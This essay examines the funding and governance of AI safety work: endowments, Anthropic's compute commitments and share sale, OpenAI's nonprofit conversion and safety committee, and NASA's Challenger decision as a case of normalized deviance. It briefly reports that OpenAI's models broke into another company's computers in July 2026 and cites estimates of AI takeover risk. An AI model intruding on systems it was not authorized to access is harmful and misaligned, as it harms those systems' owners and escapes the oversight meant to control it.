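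At a payout of 4%, $5.2 billion supports $208 million of research a year. The aircraft company was worth less in 1975, but the gap is still very large. As sole trustee, Hughes could leave the institute's wealth in his own company. After his death, the new trustees could turn it into money for research. Donors to such a charity usually can't force a change like this. In a footnote on who can enforce a charity's purpose, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites a 1979 ruling in a case against the institute for the rule that Delaware donors have no right to sue.

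The Future of Humanity Institute had willing donors almost to the end. In 2018 Open Philanthropy promised it £13.3 million. But Oxford University employed its staff. By the institute's account, the philosophy faculty that housed it froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, then declined in late 2023 to renew the remaining contracts. The university has said little about its reasons. An endowment held by the university would not have helped, because the institute would still have needed permission to employ people. Before the first grant arrives, a founder who accepts a host should get a written right to move the staff and grants elsewhere, with perhaps a year's notice.

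### What happened to microfinance lenders

Five histories are too few to show how often commercial funding changes an organization's purpose. The best data come from microfinance, because hundreds of lenders with similar aims took on commercial funding within a few decades and reported comparable statistics.

In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm studied several hundred lenders over 11 years. They mainly measured average loan size, assuming that poorer people borrow less. They also checked whether lenders moved from group loans to individual ones, from the countryside to cities, and away from women. They found no general shift toward larger loans, individual lending or cities. But lenders whose average profit or costs rose tended to make larger loans. Mersland and Strøm concluded that the best way for a lender to keep serving poor customers was to lower its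 running costs.

Later results are mixed. In 2011 Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch found that profit-seeking lenders under regular, costly government supervision kept up their profits but made larger loans and lent less to women. In 2017 Bert D'Espallier and colleagues found that average loan size grew after nonprofits became shareholder-owned companies. In 2018 Patrick Reichert pooled more than 600 published findings and showed that whether researchers saw a conflict between financial and social results depended heavily on how they measured each.

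Average loan size is a poor measure of mission drift. If a lender with 100 poor customers who borrow $200 each adds 20 shopkeepers who borrow $2,000 each, its average loan rises from $200 to $500, although it serves as many poor people as before. The measure can also miss harm. Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a charity and sold shares to the public in 2007, kept making small loans, mostly to women, but charged about 100% interest a year, including tax.

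The evidence suggests that commercial funding is most likely to cause drift when the customers an organization was founded to serve are also the most expensive to serve, but it does not show that such funding always causes drift. In a research organization, the equivalent is work that nobody will pay for, such as testing for rare failures, and the board should count that work directly.

### How large an endowment would have to be

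An endowment has to equal the yearly budget divided by the payout rate. An institute that spends $10 million a year and pays out 4% therefore needs

$10 million / 0.04 = $250 million

An institute that spends $10 million a year can run indefinitely on a $250 million endowment if its investments earn 4% a year above inflation and its costs rise only with inflation. If the investments earn 3% above inflation, the money runs out after about 47 years. If they earn 4% but costs rise two percentage points faster than inflation, as salaries for AI researchers easily might, the institute needs $10 million / (0.04 − 0.02), or $500 million.

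A founder who expects the important work to fall within 20 years can raise less money. If the organization spends the whole fund over that time and earns the same 4% return, it needs about $136 million at the start. That is still a lot to raise for perhaps 40 researchers, but a few wealthy donors could provide it, and it would give the researchers unusual freedom.

An endowment would not let research organizations train the most capable AI models. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year from September 30, 2026, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). An endowment that paid out 4% a year would need about $1.77 trillion to cover that. This is more than the whole company's value, which the November share sale put at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Anyone who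 wants to build such models has to persuade investors, customers or a government to pay.

### Anthropic's bills and its freedom to stop

Anthropic has far more cash than any earlier safety organization, and has promised to spend several times as much.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments before the share sale | 122 |
| Most the company could raise in the November 2026 share sales | 118 |
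| Revenue, July to September 2026 | 17.0 |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | 0.6 |
| Purchases and leases due in the year from September 30, 2026 | 70.7 |
| Due before the end of 2030 | 451.6 |
| Total, up to 2045 | 900.9 |

The cash figure comes from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), but Mowshowitz puts it at $131 billion. Tully also examined seven computing deals worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of them by value.

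Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers have not made matching commitments to Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It has been trying to move large customers onto multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would narrow the gap between what it owes and what its customers are committed to pay.

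Sharma (2026) proposes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that before the board approves a launch, any AI company's finance chief should model a 90-day delay. The model should show which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to staff pay. The power to order a delay is of little use if the delay would cause a financial crisis.

Anthropic would pass an extreme version of this test today. If it sold nothing for 90 days, it would lose about $17 billion in revenue and still owe nearly $18 billion for computing, plus salaries. It could survive several such quarters on the roughly $240 billion it had after the share sale, less whatever it has spent since June.

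Paying the bills will be harder later. They average about $106 billion a year up to 2030, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year and must also cover everything else. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Revenue grew by about 146% from the first quarter to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. If a pause sent customers to a rival permanently, losing them could therefore do more damage than the pause itself, and a chief executive would have to weigh that against a danger that might not be real.

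Fixed computing bills discourage a company from withdrawing a model more than from pausing training. If Anthropic pauses training, as it began to do in November, it can use the idle computers to serve customers or run safety tests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. A training pause that quarter might have saved money if the freed computers could have replaced some of those rentals. Withdrawing a model that customers already use reduces revenue without reducing the fixed bills.

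According to EconoTimes, Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can pay its bills if demand falls short. That is prudent, but weak demand and a deliberate stop are different risks, and a serious accident could bring both at once. A company can also make stopping somewhat easier by renting part of its computing on short contracts. If short-term capacity costs 50% more than long-term capacity, renting a fifth of the total that way adds 10% to the computing bill.

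### Staff and suppliers who own shares

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a clean company because he plans to raise its profits by letting it pollute more. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision won't change the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who want to keep control anticipate such a bid and adopt the dirtier strategy themselves.

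*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* extends the argument to AI companies whose founders guarded against shareholders. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic "solved for the wrong variable" because the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", staff and suppliers with a share of future profits. An ordinary shareholder can only vote, sue or sell, but engineers can also stop working and a cloud company can withhold computing power.

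Young companies pay staff in shares because they have little cash and banks rarely lend to them. Shares also make staff more willing to accept risk. Staff who live on a salary tend to dislike risky strategies because they could lose their jobs if one fails. Shares reward them if the strategy succeeds, and AI engineers can easily find another job if it doesn't.

The law review article's main evidence is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. The valuation used for employee share sales had risen from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year. A few months before his dismissal, Altman had said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers. The directors did not answer to shareholders, but their attempt still failed. The article acknowledges, however, that its account of the staff's motives is speculative.

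Anthropic's staff have even more at stake. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, though early employees surely hold most of it. The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that such stakes could influence how staff approach safety decisions. This matters because the founders may need staff support to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. NPR reports that dissolving the trust takes the consent of all seven founders and a majority of shareholder votes.

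Anthropic's suppliers also own shares, mostly without votes. Oreskovic reports that seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock in November. Withholding votes does little to reduce Anthropic's dependence on their chips and data centers. Buying from several of them helps more.

Wealth can also make staff more independent. Someone who has already sold $4 million of shares can afford to resign over a safety dispute, and many of the AI company employees who called for an international way to slow development presumably owned shares. The conflict of interest is greatest for people whose wealth is large but still tied up in company shares. Suppose an employee earns $200,000 a year and holds $4 million in shares. If a safety delay cuts the share price by 10%, she loses $400,000, or two years' pay. If she had already moved three-quarters of the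 money into other investments, she would lose $100,000. A company that wants honest objections should let staff sell early and regularly. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading.

The law review article also considers granting staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. A board that has drifted from the company's original purpose will judge safety too generously, so the article suggests leaving that judgment to an outside body like Anthropic's trust. Such awards also usually cover three years, which is too short to account for dangers that appear later.

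The other remedy is to borrow from people who share the company's purpose, on terms that penalize the company for drifting from it. The company doesn't have to repay one kind of bond if it meets its social goals. Another kind pays low interest but converts into shares if the founders abandon their mission, which reduces the other shareholders' stakes. The company could use the loans to pay staff and suppliers in cash. But few investors would lend on such terms, and they certainly wouldn't lend enough to cover Anthropic's computing bill.

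### The case for earning revenue

Amodei told the audience at Anthropic's market debut that the company's wealth "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", and promised to take as long as safety requires. Resource dependence theory offers some support for his view, because a company with thousands of customers can risk offending one. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each bring Anthropic at least $100,000 a year.

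In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which endangered a contract worth up to $200 million. Its revenue that quarter was $4.7 billion, so it could refuse more easily than RAND could have refused the air force in the 1950s. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to defense contractors. A government can therefore have more leverage than its own spending suggests.

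Revenue also gives an organization influence that a small institute can't get. A company that builds leading models can study their faults before anyone else, get a hearing from governments, and set the example for rivals that Amodei's race to the top depends on. Researchers funded by a $250 million endowment would have to ask such a company for access to its models. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2019 for its capped-profit company, when its leaders decided that donations could not pay for the computers they needed.

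But a company that doesn't depend on any single customer still depends on its customers as a group. Nearly all of them want a better model soon, and they act quickly. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. In his reading of the prospectus, self-improving AI is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to competitors without it. If he is right, the need for revenue pushes the company towards the development its founders most feared.

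Anthropic could make Amodei's promise more believable by setting aside about $18 billion, a quarter of the coming year's computing bill and less than 8% of its cash. Only the directors chosen by the trust could release the money, and only during a safety delay. Investors would know beforehand that the company might miss a revenue target on purpose, and managers could no longer argue that it can't afford to wait.

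## Converting a nonprofit into a company

A nonprofit can't sell shares. If it needs more money than donors and clients will provide, as OpenAI's leaders decided they did in 2019, it may move its assets or activities into a company that can pay investors. Lawyers call this a conversion. American law permits it, but because a charity's assets are tied to its purpose, a company that takes them must pay what they are worth, and the money must still serve that purpose or a similar one.

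### Seven steps and how they fail

State laws differ, but a careful conversion follows roughly this order.

1. Identify the charitable assets. These include money, software, patents, data and the name, along with any right to control the business or share its future profits. Those rights rarely appear in the accounts, so managers can easily leave them out. Managers may also move assets into a subsidiary a few at a time, so that no single transfer looks like a conversion.
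2. Value them. An independent appraiser estimates what a willing buyer would pay, including the extra that a buyer would pay for control. The people who hire the appraiser may expect to own shares in the new company, in which case they gain from a low figure. Federal tax law discourages this. An insider who takes more than fair value from a public charity owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if they don't return it in time.
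3. Notify the attorney general, who represents the public's interest in charities. A California charity must do so at least 20 days before it sells substantially all its assets. That is too short to check a complicated valuation. If the charity has already promised investors a deal, the attorney general must either accept it or wreck it.
4. Obtain fair payment, in cash or shares. Cash is safe but gives up any later growth. Shares keep the growth, but a charity with its whole fortune in one company has a reason to go easy on that company.
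5. Decide where the proceeds go. They should serve the old purpose, under people who have no stake in the company. In practice the same directors may stay on both sides, or the new foundation may take up popular causes that the donors never had in mind.
6. Set conditions on what the company does afterwards. Everyone can agree to a vague condition, and nobody can show later that the company broke it.
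7. Enforce them. Usually only the attorney general can sue, and that office has thousands of other charities to watch. Conditions work better with a deadline, a public report and money to pay for checking.

### Blue Cross, edX and Ought

In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, put most of its business into a subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of the subsidiary to the public for more than $500 million. Its executives argued that Blue Cross was still a nonprofit and still owned the rest, so it had not converted and owed the public nothing. Consumer advocates disagreed, and eventually so did state regulators. In 1996 Blue Cross completed its conversion, and cash and WellPoint shares worth about $3 billion went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Both still fund health work in the state.

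The two foundations sold their WellPoint shares over the following years and did not run the insurer. This did little harm to their purpose, since money can buy health care from many providers. OpenAI's purpose concerns how people build one technology, so a foundation that had OpenAI's money but no control over its models could serve only part of that purpose.

The sale of edX shows the advantage of taking cash rather than shares. Harvard and MIT founded edX in 2012 with $60 million to put university courses online, many of them free. In 2021 they sold it for $800 million to 2U, a company that helps universities run online degrees. The money stayed with a nonprofit, now called Axim Collaborative, which also kept responsibility for the open-source software behind the courses. 2U promised to keep a free option for learners. But it had borrowed heavily, and in July 2024 it filed for bankruptcy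 and its lenders took over. The nonprofit still had its cash, whereas it would have lost nearly everything if it had accepted 2U shares. Keeping the free option, however, now depended on new owners who had not made that promise.

Ought, a nonprofit AI safety research group in California, studied how to split hard questions into steps that people can check, partly so that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Its donors also paid for the early development of Elicit, a tool that helps researchers find and summarize papers. In September 2023, Ought moved Elicit into a new public benefit corporation, which raised $9 million. In early 2025, investors valued the company at about $100 million.

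A young product that earns almost nothing is hard to appraise, so the best evidence of its value is usually the price that the first outside investors pay. A charity in Ought's position can ask for shares at that price, plus a further payment if somebody later buys the company for far more. It should also publish what it received, because its donors are most likely to spot a bad bargain.

### OpenAI's ten years of restructuring

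OpenAI registered as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015, and its founders expected donations to pay for the research. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company explains that they changed their minds because the research needed much more computing as it advanced. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing as the first GPT had two years earlier.

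In 2019 OpenAI's board created a company whose investors could earn only a limited multiple of their money, at most 100 times for the first investors. The nonprofit moved some of its assets into the company in exchange for a capped stake and the right to all profit left after everyone else had reached their caps. OpenAI says an independent valuation showed the stake to be fair. The nonprofit kept full control, and OpenAI warned investors that the company might never make a profit.

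In December 2024, a year after its board fired and rehired Sam Altman, OpenAI announced that a public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science, and the press reported that it would get a stake worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, points out that the nonprofit would have had only a minority shareholder's powers.

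In February 2025 Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who by then ran a competitor, led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused. Musk had obvious reasons to make trouble for OpenAI, so his bid was not a neutral appraisal, but it made $30 billion look like a low price for the nonprofit to accept for giving up control.

The board was also negotiating under pressure that OpenAI had accepted. According to its letter, many investors had declined to invest under the old structure, and those who did invest did so on the condition that it change soon. By the time the attorney general sees a valuation, a charity that has taken money on such terms is already partly committed to converting.

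On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped the main part of the plan and left the nonprofit in control, although it still intended to remove the profit caps. The Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to check the terms.

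Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed in October 2025 not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. Microsoft, which could also have blocked the deal, consented in return for new partnership terms and a $135 billion stake, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism. The stake was worth slightly more than what the nonprofit received. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's statement, which compares the old structure with the plan and the outcome.

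| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | The nonprofit's board | The company's own board | A company board that the nonprofit appoints |
| If purpose and profit conflict | Purpose comes first | At best, directors balance the two | Purpose comes first on safety and security, and directors balance the two on everything else |
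| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Who governs human-level AI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, except on safety and security |

The warrant is a right to receive more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

Fortune described OpenAI as ceding almost three-quarters of nonprofit control, but that fraction refers to who owns the shares.

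### What the attorneys general obtained

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of the terms, and Delaware's nearly match it.

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
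- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The company must give the foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides what is reasonable.
- Each year the company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission.
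- The foundation must tell California at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense.

OpenAI's agreement with California has stronger terms than those of a typical public benefit corporation, where only shareholders can sue. A court in San Francisco can settle disputes about it, and OpenAI can't end it without the state's consent.

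But the agreement has several weak points. Its central rule covers "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as one. A decision to release a model clearly does, but lobbying against a safety bill or speeding up research because a rival is catching up may not. OpenAI also has not published the September 2024 board document that details the committee's powers.

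The foundation's power to appoint directors also depends on a special class of shares, and under the memorandum the foundation's own board decides whether to give them up. Other shareholders can dismiss directors too, by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Assuming one vote per share, the foundation's 26% makes this difficult, because dismissing a director it supported would take 90% of the remaining votes. If the foundation sold most of its ordinary shares and kept 5%, it would be financially safer but less able to protect the directors it had chosen, because the required portion of the remaining votes would fall to 70%.

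### What the profit cap was worth

The nonprofit's share of the company rose from a reported 2% to 26%, but in exchange it gave up its claim to all profit above the caps. An example with invented numbers shows how much that could matter.

Let *V* be the company's total lifetime value to its owners, in billions of today's dollars. Suppose that under the old structure the nonprofit gets 2% until investors and staff have received their combined cap of $740 billion, after which it gets everything. Its total is then the larger of 0.02*V* and *V* − 740. Under the new structure it gets 0.26*V*. Suppose also that the warrant raises its share to 35% once the company is worth $5 trillion.

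| Total value | Nonprofit gets, with cap | Nonprofit gets, without cap | Without cap, with warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion (2%) | $26 billion | $26 billion |
| $500 billion | $10 billion (2%) | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $260 billion (26%) | $260 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.26 trillion (63%) | $520 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.26 trillion (85%) | $1.3 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
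| $10 trillion | $9.26 trillion (93%) | $2.6 trillion | $3.5 trillion |

The nonprofit gains from removing the cap if the company is worth less than $1 trillion and loses if it is worth more. The losses are much larger than the gains, so a fair price depends on how likely the very large values are. If there is a 90% chance that the company is worth $500 billion, a 9% chance of $2 trillion and a 1% chance of $10 trillion, the old rights are worth $215 billion on average and the new ones, with the warrant, $199 billion. If those chances are instead 60%, 30% and 10%, the old rights are worth $1.31 trillion and the new ones $584 billion.

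OpenAI is trying to build highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A company that succeeded at this could easily be worth more than $2 trillion. The exchange is therefore a better deal for the nonprofit if OpenAI fails at its main aim than if it succeeds. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. In the more optimistic example, it would have needed 69%.

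OpenAI can reasonably object that the old rights were worth less than they appear, because a company that can't attract investors will never be worth $10 trillion. But in the optimistic example, the new terms are the better deal only if keeping the cap would have reduced the chance of each large outcome by more than 56%. OpenAI has not disclosed its actual caps or the number of shares the warrant could bring, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation with real figures. The attorneys general had more information but have not published the valuation they relied on.

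### Musk's suit

Musk, one of OpenAI's largest early donors, sued the company, Altman and others in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a source of private wealth. Donors usually cannot bring such suits, so Musk argued that OpenAI had accepted his money on the understanding that it would remain a charity for the public's benefit. OpenAI replied that he wanted to damage a competitor.

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On May 18 the jury found that he had waited too long to sue, because he knew or should have known about the conduct he complained of before the legal deadline passed. The jury was advisory, and the judge adopted its finding.

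OpenAI won Musk's lawsuit, but the jury did not decide whether it had broken a promise to its donors, so news reports that say the verdict cleared the conversion overstate it. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in 2019, and a donor who waits to see how such a change turns out may lose the right to object. An attorney general's power to enforce the October 2025 agreement doesn't depend on when Musk sued.

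The trial also put OpenAI's directors under oath, which no annual report would have done.

### The first year under the agreement

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had resisted. This is the best public evidence that the foundation uses its powers, and it suggests that a guardian is more willing to delay a release than to dismiss a chief executive. But Kolter did not give enough detail to show how much the delays harmed the company, and a committee that asks only for delays that do little harm will rarely meet resistance.

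In less reassuring testimony, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Under the agreement, though, the foundation is supposed to check whether the company does so.

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September.

| Its finding | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
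| Presumed compliant, with no public sign of a breach | 8 |
| Partly compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain, or too early to tell | 3 |

The campaign could confirm five commitments, including that OpenAI keeps its headquarters in California and its charter on its website. Most of those it couldn't confirm concern contracts, meetings and decisions that outsiders can't see. The campaign has opposed the restructuring from the start, so it has a reason to judge strictly, but it explains every rating and gives OpenAI credit for the committee's delays.

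One potential breach concerns the rule on safety decisions, because OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers in July 2026. The campaign Not For Private Gain could not find out whether the committee knew about earlier warning signs. Another potential breach concerns resources, because the committee consists of part-time directors and the campaign found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation also had no chief executive.

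The third is the independence of the directors. In early September the foundation had ten, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. By the campaign's count, six of the ten had business ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor's own company, for instance, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Under the agreement, a director is not independent if they have a relationship that could compromise their judgement, but the company's board decides which relationships count.

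The overlap between the two boards matters even if the directors are honest. If the committee wanted to halt a profitable model and the company's executives objected, the foundation could remove directors who sided with the executives. But those same directors would hold most of the votes on their removal. California's remedy is a yearly course on the directors' separate duties to the foundation and the company, which the company's compliance officer helps teach.

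On September 9, 2026, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and the safety committee. He does not sit on the company's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year, his appointment met the requirement for a second foundation director who is not on the company's board, about six weeks before the deadline. It left nine of the foundation's 11 directors on both boards.

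The choice of Christiano suggests that the foundation wanted more than a quiet committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% and said that AI laboratories should stop their work on better algorithms "right now". But he has only one vote, and OpenAI has not stopped that work.

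The first mission report was due around the end of October. OpenAI had not published it by September, when Not For Private Gain suggested eight topics for it to cover. The most useful would be the company's definition of "safety and security", a record of when the committee used its powers, and an account of how directors handled conflicts between the two boards. A report that listed only free products and grants would meet the literal terms of the agreement but would not show whether the foundation controls anything.

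On November 17, California sued OpenAI's foundation and the company. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that July's attack was foreseeable. Bonta sued under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances, which also apply to companies that have never been charities. The suit shows that the state is willing to confront OpenAI after approving its restructuring. A court may now examine the company's safety decisions before OpenAI's directors have publicly explained their part in them.

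### A very rich foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's tax return made news in December 2026 because the foundation appeared to be the largest charity in the United States by assets. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that, at the end of 2025, its shares were worth $140.2 billion and its rights to more shares were worth $26.8 billion. OpenAI has since raised money at a valuation of $852 billion, and Not For Private Gain estimated in September that the foundation's shares alone were worth at least $190 billion.

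The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, it has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million of that. But $1 billion is only 0.6% of the foundation's $167 billion in assets. A private foundation of that size would generally have to spend about 5% of its assets a year, or more than $8 billion. Part of the gap exists because the OpenAI Foundation is not subject to that rule and its shares in OpenAI, an unlisted company, are hard to sell. But OpenAI's leaders expect AI to transform the world within a few years, so they have less reason than most donors to save for later.

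Nearly all this wealth depends on the company that the foundation oversees. If halting a model lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $17 billion, roughly 400 times what it gave away in 2025. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant adds to this financial pressure. The foundation qualifies only if the share price grows by an average of nearly 17% a year for 15 years, so it may lose a great deal by being cautious.

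The trustees of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute solved a similar problem by selling Hughes Aircraft. The OpenAI Foundation can't copy them completely, since its purpose includes controlling the company. But its power to appoint directors comes from its special shares, so once OpenAI is listed, it could gradually sell ordinary shares while keeping enough to make it hard for other shareholders to remove the directors it appoints.

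### Judging the exchange

The attorneys general have a good case if the outcome is compared with the December 2024 plan, which would have made the nonprofit a wealthy grantmaker with no special say over OpenAI's models. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he won would keep charitable assets on their intended purpose and make safety a priority. But the December 2024 plan was an opening offer, and almost any outcome would compare well with it. Compared with the 2019 structure, the nonprofit lost its direct control over most decisions and its claim to the largest profits.

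The two officials also had their own interests. OpenAI's first promise in the California agreement is to keep its headquarters in the state, which is good for Californian jobs but does nothing for AI safety. Jennings represented OpenAI's beneficiaries, whom her office identified as "all of humanity", but only Delaware's voters can remove her.

OpenAI called its new structure the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. It made a better argument in its letter to Bonta, that companies with no charitable purpose would build the technology first if a charity couldn't afford enough computers. But this argument could justify giving investors anything they asked for. Anthropic's share sale is some evidence of what investors needed, since its buyers accepted almost no influence but faced no limit on their profits. OpenAI may well have had to remove the caps on profits to compete for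 money. It is much harder to believe that OpenAI had to end the nonprofit's control, as it first proposed, although investors may have been less accommodating in 2024.

Some critics regard the transaction as a loss of charitable property. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit, and cited Blue Cross as the precedent. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told its reporter that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". The critics are right about the money if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its leaders hope, and probably wrong if it doesn't. They are right about independence either way, because most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also run the company, whereas the Blue Cross foundations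 got directors who did not run the insurer.

Not For Private Gain takes a position between these two, calling the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan. That seems fair, and the outcome could still improve. The attorneys general could press for a majority of the foundation's directors to have no seat on the company's board, and for a permanent staff who answer to the safety committee. Neither change would reduce shareholders' profits unless the committee then found something it had to stop.

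Officials should strengthen the OpenAI foundation soon, because the company expects to sell shares to the public in 2027 or earlier. OpenAI needs the foundation's written approval to create new kinds of shares that can vote on directors. If a sale would reduce the foundation's rights, California will have as little as 21 days to object. Once millions of people own shares, any official who tries to strengthen the foundation will have to explain to them why their investment has lost value.

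## Keeping a safety team's standards inside a commercial laboratory

The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but it relies on staff well below it to report problems. Those staff decide every day which test results are worrying and which are normal. Their idea of normal can change over several years while their job titles, checklists and written duties stay the same.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

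The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated departures from its own safety standard as normal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she used NASA's records to study why the agency launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986, even though engineers had argued against it the night before. Hot gas leaked through a joint in a booster rocket, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

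Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the designers expected hot gas never to damage them. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it did. Vaughan found that NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, responded with a sequence of steps that they went on to repeat:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. They formally recorded that the risk was higher than they had thought.
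3. They studied the evidence. Their tests suggested, for example, that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal.
4. They and their managers formally accepted the risk and wrote down why.
5. The shuttle flew and came back, which seemed to prove them right.

Each time NASA accepted erosion of the booster's O-rings, that damage became the standard for judging the next flight. At first any erosion was surprising, but later only erosion worse than before was. On a flight in April 1985, gas got past one O-ring and damaged its backup. NASA's booster managers formally barred further launches until engineers had dealt with the problem, then waived the restriction for every flight up to and including Challenger's last. Vaughan concluded that people had mostly followed the rules.

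Successful flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The shuttle had already flown 24 times without disaster. If every flight had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance that all 24 would succeed.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA's managers objected that gas had also got past a seal at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, where one of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its advice. The engineers had a stronger case than they presented. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, heat had damaged seals on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there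 would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, still considered the damage dangerous. Six months before the launch, he had warned in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew. But the officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it.

### Why the pattern came back

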